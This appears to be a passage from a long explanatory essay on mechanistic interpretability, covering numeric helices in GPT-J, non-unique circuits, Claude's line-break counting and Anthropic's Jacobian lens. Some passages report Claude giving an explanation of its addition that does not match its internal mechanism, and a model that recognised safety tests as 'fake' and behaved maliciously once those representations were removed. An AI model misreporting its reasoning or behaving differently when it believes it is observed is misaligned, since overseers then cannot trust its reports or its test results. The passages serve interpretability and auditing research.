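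Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. Copying the full vector for a number into a run with a different number raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. Copying only the nine-dimensional helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions along which the vectors varied most. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition, but it did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. They also couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and they acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

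The two accounts differ partly in how finely they describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's activity follows the circle of ten and peaks when the sum ends in 8. We can correctly describe the neuron as applying a rule for sums that end in 8 or as reading one part of the helix. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) lists studies that describe number representations as circular, linear or helical. These descriptions may also be compatible, since a helix contains circles and a line.

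But there is also a factual question about GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, the two models both teams studied. Do they first represent the sum and then read the answer from it, or do many separate rules work out parts of the answer directly from the two numbers? Patching a helix for the sum into GPT-J moved it towards the right answer, which supports the idea that it represents the sum. Heuristics might still build that helix, since neither team showed the model carrying out the trigonometry.

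### What Claude does and what it reports

In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, the last digit is 5, so if the rough estimate narrows the sum to the nineties, the answer must be 95. This would fit well with a helix, whose line could supply the size and whose circle of ten could supply the digit. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-J are different models, so evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other.

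When asked how it got its answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. That method is correct, but the researchers found a different mechanism inside the model. Written explanations of addition nearly always describe carrying, so we would expect a language model to give that explanation whatever it had done internally. Claude's explanation is therefore poor evidence about its mechanism.

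Other accounts concern models that receive numbers in a different form, so a digit-by-digit circuit in one model doesn't refute a helix in another. GPT-J receives "59" as one token, while some models receive each digit separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such models must need extra steps to put the digits together. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for different digit positions, which interventions confirmed, and describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

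### Two circuits for one calculation

Some disagreements may disappear as researchers collect more data, but others can remain even if they test every part of a network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with three neurons:

- Neuron 1 outputs x if x is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- Neuron 2 does the same.
- Neuron 3 always outputs x.

The network's output is neuron 1 − neuron 2 + neuron 3, which always equals x. We can look for the circuit, the parts of the network that produce this behaviour, by setting some neurons to zero and checking whether the output stays the same.

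| Neurons kept | Output for x = 0.5 | Output for x = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Only 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.5 |

If we test only numbers from 0 to 1, neuron 1 alone reproduces the network perfectly, and so does neuron 3 alone. A search that removes one neuron at a time would find neither of these circuits, because removing any single neuron from the full network changes the output. We would wrongly conclude that all three neurons are necessary.

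A single circuit can also have several interpretations. Suppose a network computes "exclusive or" the way Malach's linear predictor did. One neuron outputs the sum of the two bits, another outputs 1 only if both are 1, and the answer depends on the first minus twice the second. We could say the first neuron counts the 1s, or that it detects whether there is at least one. If we replace either neuron's value with its value for a different input, both interpretations correctly predict the network's new answer.

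In 2025, Méloux and colleagues enumerated the possible explanations of tiny networks trained on logical functions to see how often several fit the same network. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found many circuits without errors, many interpretations of each circuit and many algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. Enumerating every candidate is possible only for very small networks, so we can't directly infer from this result how many explanations a language model has.

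Some evidence suggests that the problem affects larger models too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds signs of it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pre-trained models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. The results also depended heavily on the test used. In one experiment, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

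Networks that behave the same way can use different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that could all tell with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s. The smallest group of units that carried this information had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This variation doesn't show that several explanations fit the same network, because each network might still have a single best explanation.

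### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose a variable in the algorithm, such as the carry in a sum, and a map that matches it to some part of the network's activations. They then replace that part with the value it takes on another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

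For example, 27 + 15 = 42 has a carry of 1, because 7 + 5 = 12. The sum 21 + 13 has no carry. If a network adds by carrying, copying its representation of the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. This test is much stricter than checking whether a probe can read the carry.

In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that the test becomes almost worthless if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under their assumptions, any algorithm can then match any network that gives the same outputs. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible output, some activation in the layer leads to it.

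Suppose the network is adding 27 and 15. It keeps both numbers in its activations but never computes a carry. A sufficiently complicated map can decode both numbers and compute the carry itself. When the test requires a carry of 0, the map can choose activations that make the network answer 32. The network then passes the test even though only the map computes a carry.

Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in practice, using a task in which a model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". With a powerful enough map, language models with random parameters scored as a perfect match for the correct algorithm, even though they couldn't do the task at all.

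### Controls that expose false success

Random networks are also a useful control for sparse dictionaries. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters and had software label the entries. The labels scored about as well as those for trained transformers. This can happen because even a random network gives different tokens different vectors. An entry that is active on the word "dog" can therefore have an accurate label even though the network has learned nothing about dogs.

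A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned. The evidence is stronger if a dictionary trained on a random network fails the same test. The chess dictionaries passed this control. Dictionaries trained on a random network recovered almost nothing of the board, since reconstructing a position from a list of moves takes more than recognising the latest token.

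Kantamneni and Tegmark used a different control, fitting their helix to the numbers in a shuffled order. The shuffled fit had no causal effect on the model's answers, so the real helix didn't succeed just because its formula was flexible.

A label can also fit the passages on which an entry is most active and still fail on new text. Suppose the top twenty such passages all mention prices, but in new text the entry is active on only 100 of the 1,000 passages that mention prices and on 300 that don't. The label "prices" then describes only a quarter of the passages on which the entry is active, and the entry is inactive on 90 per cent of the passages that mention prices.

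Nikankin and colleagues assigned a rule to a neuron if the problems that activated it overlapped with those the rule covered by more than a set threshold. Some neurons still failed to respond to problems that their rule covered. On average, the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, but these neurons together gave slightly less support to the right number. Predicting an error therefore required measuring how strongly the neurons acted, as well as knowing their rules.

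### How to choose an explanation

One response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, such as weighted sums, so that the map can't perform much of the calculation. Most researchers already do this. But networks can store information in ways that weighted sums can't read, as when two rare features share one number. A limit strict enough to rule out false explanations may therefore rule out correct ones too. Testing the same kind of map on a random network at least shows how much of the map's success comes from the map itself rather than from what the original network learned.

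Testing explanations on new inputs can also rule some out. In the example with three neurons, a single negative number shows that neuron 1 doesn't reproduce the network and neuron 3 does. Longer sums can similarly test claims about addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) studied a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. A probe could read the last digits of the two numbers from the model, but hardly anything about the last digit of their sum. Improving the model's representation of the sum's last digit did not give it a general method, and its accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. But new inputs can't distinguish explanations that make the same predictions for every input.

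Another response is to prefer the shorter explanation, but an explanation's length depends on the terms used. Networks that do modular multiplication seemed to have no compact explanation when researchers analysed them using the frequencies that work for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simple one by ordering the numbers as powers of a chosen number. With numbers that wrap round at 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. In these terms, the networks turn multiplication into addition. An explanation that looks long may therefore be short in better terms. Finding the shortest circuit is also hard, as the failed one-at-a-time search showed.

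Several explanations can also be worth keeping because they serve different purposes. Someone who wants to know which modular sums a network will find difficult needs the details of the pizza algorithm, while the more general account is better for comparing networks of different designs. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that researchers can arrive at different circuits by making different but defensible choices in their analysis, and that these circuits were not functionally interchangeable. An auditor could therefore reach conflicting conclusions depending on which circuit they relied on.

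Two explanations are compatible if they predict the same result for every intervention, even if one gives more detail. If they predict different results for an intervention, at least one prediction must be wrong. Researchers could test this in GPT-J by changing the helix for the sum while leaving the two original numbers unchanged. If the neurons that implement heuristics in later layers responded to the new sum, they would be using the helix as input. If they still responded to the original numbers, the two accounts would describe separate mechanisms.

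## Whether human words can express what the vectors hold

Even a calculation that researchers have worked out can be hard to put into ordinary words. One example is how a language model decides where to end a line. Many emails, court rulings and programs have lines of limited width, and a person can see when a line is full. A language model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token contains. Claude 3.5 Haiku still puts the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line of a text.

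Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how a language model decides when to start a new line. In one example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters and leaves eight. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs nine characters with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs only four and fits.

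### How Claude counts characters

The count comes mostly from attention heads in the first two layers. Near the start of a line, a head attends only to the preceding line break. After a certain number of tokens, it starts spreading its attention over recent tokens. The attention that remains on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far, and the head converts this into characters at about four per token.

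Suppose a head attends only to the line break for the first 4 tokens, and can then spread its attention over 8 tokens. It adds a vector that stands for about 16 characters if all its attention is on the break, and about 48 if none is. It also corrects the estimate when the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Different heads shift attention away from the break at different distances, and the sum of their rough estimates is much more accurate than any single estimate. Five heads in the first layer explain 93 per cent of the variation in the character count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97 per cent.

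The model stores the count as a position on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation between the averages. In these dimensions the counts form a twisted curve that looks like a helix from some angles. Ten entries of a sparse dictionary cover the curve in overlapping stretches. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65.

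A curve is useful because the model has to compare the count with the width of the line. If it stored both as distances along one direction, the dot product that attention uses would multiply them. The product grows as either number grows, so it doesn't peak where the two match.

If counts and widths are points on a circle, the dot product of a count and a width is highest when their angles match. Suppose each character corresponds to one degree, so a count of 42 is at 42 degrees and a width of 50 is at 50 degrees. An attention head can rotate every count forward by 5 degrees, so that the dot product is highest when the count is 5 less than the width, whatever the width is. For a width of 50, that count is 45, and for a width of 80, it is 75. As in modular addition, neighbouring numbers on a single circle are hard to tell apart, but a curve that twists through six dimensions can keep them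 further apart.

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a version of this method:

1. It stores the width of the previous line at the token for the line break.
2. Certain attention heads transform the counts so that each one lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine between the best-matching directions rises from about 0.25 to nearly 1. These heads therefore attend strongly to the line break when the current line is almost full.
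3. Several such heads, each with a different offset, together estimate how many characters remain. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.
4. Late in the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions. A weighted sum can subtract one from the other to determine whether the word fits.

When Gurnee and colleagues applied this last rule to real text, it had an AUC of 0.91. This means that, given a randomly chosen place where the line should break and another where it shouldn't, the rule ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time.

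Experiments that altered the model's activations support the account. Removing the count dimensions from an early layer greatly increased the loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

The account also helped the researchers find a strange mistake. Some of the counting heads also attend to the symbols "@@", which mark positions in a common format for listing changes to code. When the researchers inserted these symbols into the text about aluminum without changing the length of its lines, the symbols drew attention away from the line breaks and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect were mostly related to code.

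### What we understand afterwards

The main quantities in this account have ordinary names, such as the width of the line and the number of characters left. The six dimensions of the curve don't, and nobody can picture all of them at once, but mathematics can describe the curve and its rotation briefly. We can therefore follow what the model does without having a word for each number.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines earlier lines of different lengths into one estimate of the width, how it handles words made of several tokens, or what it does when the likely next words differ in length. They also describe the choice of "aluminum" only through dictionary entries, without a geometric account.

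The researchers first tried to understand the calculation with probes and patching, but made little progress because they didn't know what to look for. For instance, they hadn't expected the model to store the width only at line breaks. The sparse dictionary helped them find the right quantities, but dozens of its entries seemed vaguely about line breaks until they tested them on text with controlled widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* similarly found that automatic labels for dictionary entries often miss their role in counting.

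Even correct labels can give a needlessly complicated explanation, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". A list of ten entries and all their interactions is harder to follow than one curve that an attention head rotates. But they could draw the curve only because they could already measure the number of characters in a line. They have no general method for finding the simpler description of a concept that nobody can define.

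The details may also vary between models. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the work on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reports a disagreement with Anthropic's result. A neater shape doesn't guarantee better counting either. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a model fine-tuned directly on line breaking had an average error of 4.6 characters. A model trained to match an idealised helix had an average error of 7.3 characters, even though its geometry had the higher alignment score over the full range of counts.

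### New words for unfamiliar concepts

People already had the idea of a character count, but a model might also use concepts that people have never formed. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that we need new words for such concepts. Their example is AlphaGo, a program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised top players, and AlphaGo went on to win. It may have chosen the move based on a general pattern on the board that Go players had no name for.

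Hewitt and colleagues think new words would help with familiar concepts too. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word, like McDermott's neutral name for a program's main loop, would remind researchers that the neuron probably doesn't track exactly what people mean by sentiment. Users could also combine new words with old ones, for example to ask for an answer that is good by the model's standards but also short.

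To show how this could work, the researchers added a token for a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model, and trained only that token's vector. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so it behaved exactly as before unless someone used the new word. Each training example paired a request containing the word with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

One new word stood for obeying a length limit. When the researchers asked in ordinary English for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never met the limit. It met the limit much more often when the new word replaced "ensure" in the request.

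Another new word stood for variety. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten attempts 69 per cent of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20 per cent even after a hundred attempts. With the new word, its guesses varied much more.

These two experiments teach human concepts to a model, and only the third creates a word for a concept of the model's own. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a word for what distinguished high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. Answers averaged 3.8 when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often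 among its lowest-scoring answers, so the new word seems to have captured something about how Gemma grades.

But we learned this by reading the answers and describing them in ordinary English. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They also accept that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in existing words, but reply that a language without the word "house" would be very awkward. This is a good argument that new words would be convenient, but it doesn't establish the claim in their title that we can't understand AI without them.

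### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a better test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts, because we can measure whether their moves improve. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many close matches between its activations and human chess concepts, so learning the same task can produce the same concepts even without a shared language.

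Human concepts may match the vectors only partly. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". The deeper layers may instead have already used these concepts to evaluate moves and no longer keep them in a readable form. In the Othello network, a linear probe for colours missed a simple representation of the board, so a probe's failure doesn't prove that a concept is absent.

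Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lacked. They searched for a direction that separated AlphaZero's activations along a line of play it preferred from those along one it rejected. For example, if the activations are (2, 0, 1) for the preferred line and (1, 2, 1) for the rejected one, the direction (1, −1, 0) gives dot products of 2 and −1. If the same direction separates good lines from bad ones in many positions, it may represent a general chess concept.

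Most directions found this way would be useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them for concepts that were teachable and new. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether this student chose better moves in other positions. They tested whether it was new by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games.

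The researchers then taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had won some kind of world championship title. The players first tried a set of puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles that illustrated the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first set.

The study shows that the strongest human players can learn something from directions in a network's activations, even when nobody knew beforehand what the directions stood for. With only four players, though, it is hard to tell whether they learned a particular concept or got used to AlphaZero's style. They learned from examples rather than definitions, so a person can pick up a machine's concept before anyone has a word for it. The evidence that the person and the machine have the same concept is that they choose the same moves.

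### Asking a model what an activation means

Teaching a grandmaster takes too long to be a general way of reading activations. It is quicker to train a language model to translate them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to take activations as part of their input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. One could give such a model an activation from the text about aluminum and ask whether the line is nearly full.

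It is hard to tell whether an oracle's answer describes the activation or comes from the oracle's own reasoning. Suppose a model is given the text "the capital of the state that contains Dallas", and an oracle outputs "Austin" as its description of one of the model's activations. The activation may represent Austin, but the oracle might also recover only "capital" and "Dallas" from it and infer the rest. The same problem arises when a complicated map computes the carry for a network that doesn't compute it. Researchers could help distinguish the two cases by changing the activation so that the model answers "Sacramento". A faithful oracle's description should then change too.

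Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found another way to check a translation. They trained new words for seven kinds of answer in a small Gemma model, had the model describe what each word meant, and then put the description into the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how far the word and the description each moved the model's answers from its usual ones toward the training examples, as a percentage of the full difference. A figure above 100 means the answers went beyond the training examples.

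| Kind of answer | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions usually worked well, although Gemma had not been trained to describe these words. The description for "like" was the exception in the table. It left out most of what the word did, which shows why the check is necessary.

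People may not understand a description even if it passes the check. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" sounds meaningless to an English speaker, but it reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

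A description can also pass the test while being partly wrong. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as producing truncated sentences, missing words and random characters. Someone who followed that description would give bad answers, but a fluent false statement is bad in a different way. The test can miss this difference in meaning because it only measures whether a description has the same effect on a score as the word.

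### The words that Claude is ready to say

Some activations may be easier to translate than others because the model itself can put them into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents a method for finding these. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation would affect the scores of all tokens, both immediately and at later positions. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts. In symbols, the readout for an activation h is

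softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where J is the matrix of average effects on the final layer's vector, norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is its final matrix. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix.

Averaging over contexts shows a direction's general tendency but can hide its effect in a particular context. If a direction raises the score of "halfway" by 0.3 in one context and 0.1 in another, its average effect is 0.2 and the lens will show the word. If the effects are +0.6 and −0.6, the average is zero and the lens will not show the word, however important the direction is in both contexts.

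When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. But in the middle layers, the lens showed words related to introspection, such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the lens showed the next token instead. The readout therefore contains more than an early prediction of the next token.

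When the researchers suppressed these representations, Claude could still write fluently, parse its input and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations of words such as "honest" reversed most of the improvement. This is much stronger evidence than a readable list of words, because it connects what the model would say with what it does.

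### How much lies outside

The paper calls the part that the lens can translate the J-space, and most of the model's features lie outside it. Apolo, a software company, says the J-space accounts for "just a few percent" of the variation in the activations. Braun and colleagues found that a large variation can have almost no effect on the output, and a small one can decide the answer, so this share doesn't measure how much the J-space affects the output.

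Any such share also depends on which combinations of word directions count. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so adding up enough word directions could produce almost any activation. The paper therefore counts only combinations of a few directions, with no negative weights. For example, if three directions lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, using one at a time covers only three rays from the centre, while combining two covers the whole plane. The paper acknowledges that its limit on the number of directions is somewhat arbitrary.

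Some of the most basic processing lies outside the J-space. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens gives mostly meaningless words. Claude 3.5 Haiku builds its character count in the first two layers, where a similar lens would probably miss it, but Gurnee and colleagues could describe the count with geometry. People may therefore still be able to describe something outside the J-space, but they have to find another way to do it because the model isn't ready to output a word for it.

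The basic lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and deliberately reason with. The comparison is about what the representations do, and the researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### From words to beliefs

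The lens gives a list of words rather than a statement, so its output can be interpreted in several ways. During some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional". The word "fake" alone doesn't specify what is fake or how confident the model is. The model may have represented that the situation was fake, only considered the possibility, or simply been processing a text about forgery. Experiments can narrow this down. When the researchers removed such representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well, which suggests that the representations had affected its behaviour.

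In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes interpreting AI systems through propositional attitudes, such as believing, suspecting or wanting something to be true. An ideal method would keep a log of a system's attitudes as they change, with entries such as "believes that the user is testing it" and "wants the test to end." These entries are more informative than a list of concepts, and they can explain an action in the way we usually explain what people do.

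The line-break study shows how demanding this would be. Probes could read Claude's count of the characters in the current line only with a typical error of about 5, so it would be more accurate to say that Claude represents the line as having roughly 42 characters than exactly 42. The activation might best correspond to a range of probabilities. We would also have to decide whether a count that only helps to place line breaks qualifies as a belief. Chalmers's proposal requires some account of what makes an internal state mean one thing and not another, though it doesn't require that the system be conscious.

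### How much translation should we expect?

Some researchers hope eventually to reverse-engineer whole networks. Their best argument is that partial knowledge can't easily show that something is absent. An auditor who has found ten harmless mechanisms in a model, for example, still can't be sure that no input will make it leak a password. A language model is also unusually easy to study, because researchers can read and change every number in it and repeat the same run as often as they like. The line-break study suggests that at least some mechanisms are orderly once someone finds the right description.

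Hewitt and colleagues object that a complete map might not bring understanding. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to explain how the system works. Network researchers are better placed, since they also know the strength of every connection. But the amount of work is a serious problem. Another team found that line breaking was one of the 400 most prominent skills of a model with only 70 million parameters. Seven researchers studied that one skill in Claude 3.5 Haiku and left several parts of it unexplained.

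In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for a more modest aim: researchers should choose problems that matter for safety and judge methods by measurable progress on them, without waiting for a full account of the network. On this approach, the Jacobian lens is valuable if it helps auditors notice when a model recognises that it is being tested, even if it misses most of the network's features. A clear task also makes researchers less likely to accept an explanation only because it sounds plausible. But success on the chosen tasks may not carry over to problems that nobody thought to test, where a hidden mechanism would matter most.

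Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more pessimistic about mechanisms. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that a system as complex as a language model probably can't be compressed into an explanation a person could grasp. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, as much as the text of 27,000 books of 300 pages, and the largest models are far bigger. If a short explanation could capture everything the model can do, we could presumably have written a short program instead of training a network.

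This is a strong argument against a complete explanation short enough for a person to understand. It is weaker against explanations of particular behaviours, which can leave out almost everything else in the model. An account of line breaking, for example, need not mention the birthdays or chemical formulas stored in the same parameters. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour working from the top down, starting with patterns across many activations instead of individual neurons and circuits. They can therefore accept much of what Nanda and colleagues want to do, while rejecting the hope that explaining small mechanisms will eventually lead to an understanding of the whole.

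How much a description in words has to leave out depends on the question. The number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the word are enough to predict whether Claude will put "aluminum" on the next line. But to know whether any string of symbols will disrupt the count, one would also have to find cases such as "@@", and the everyday concept of line length wouldn't lead anyone to look for them.
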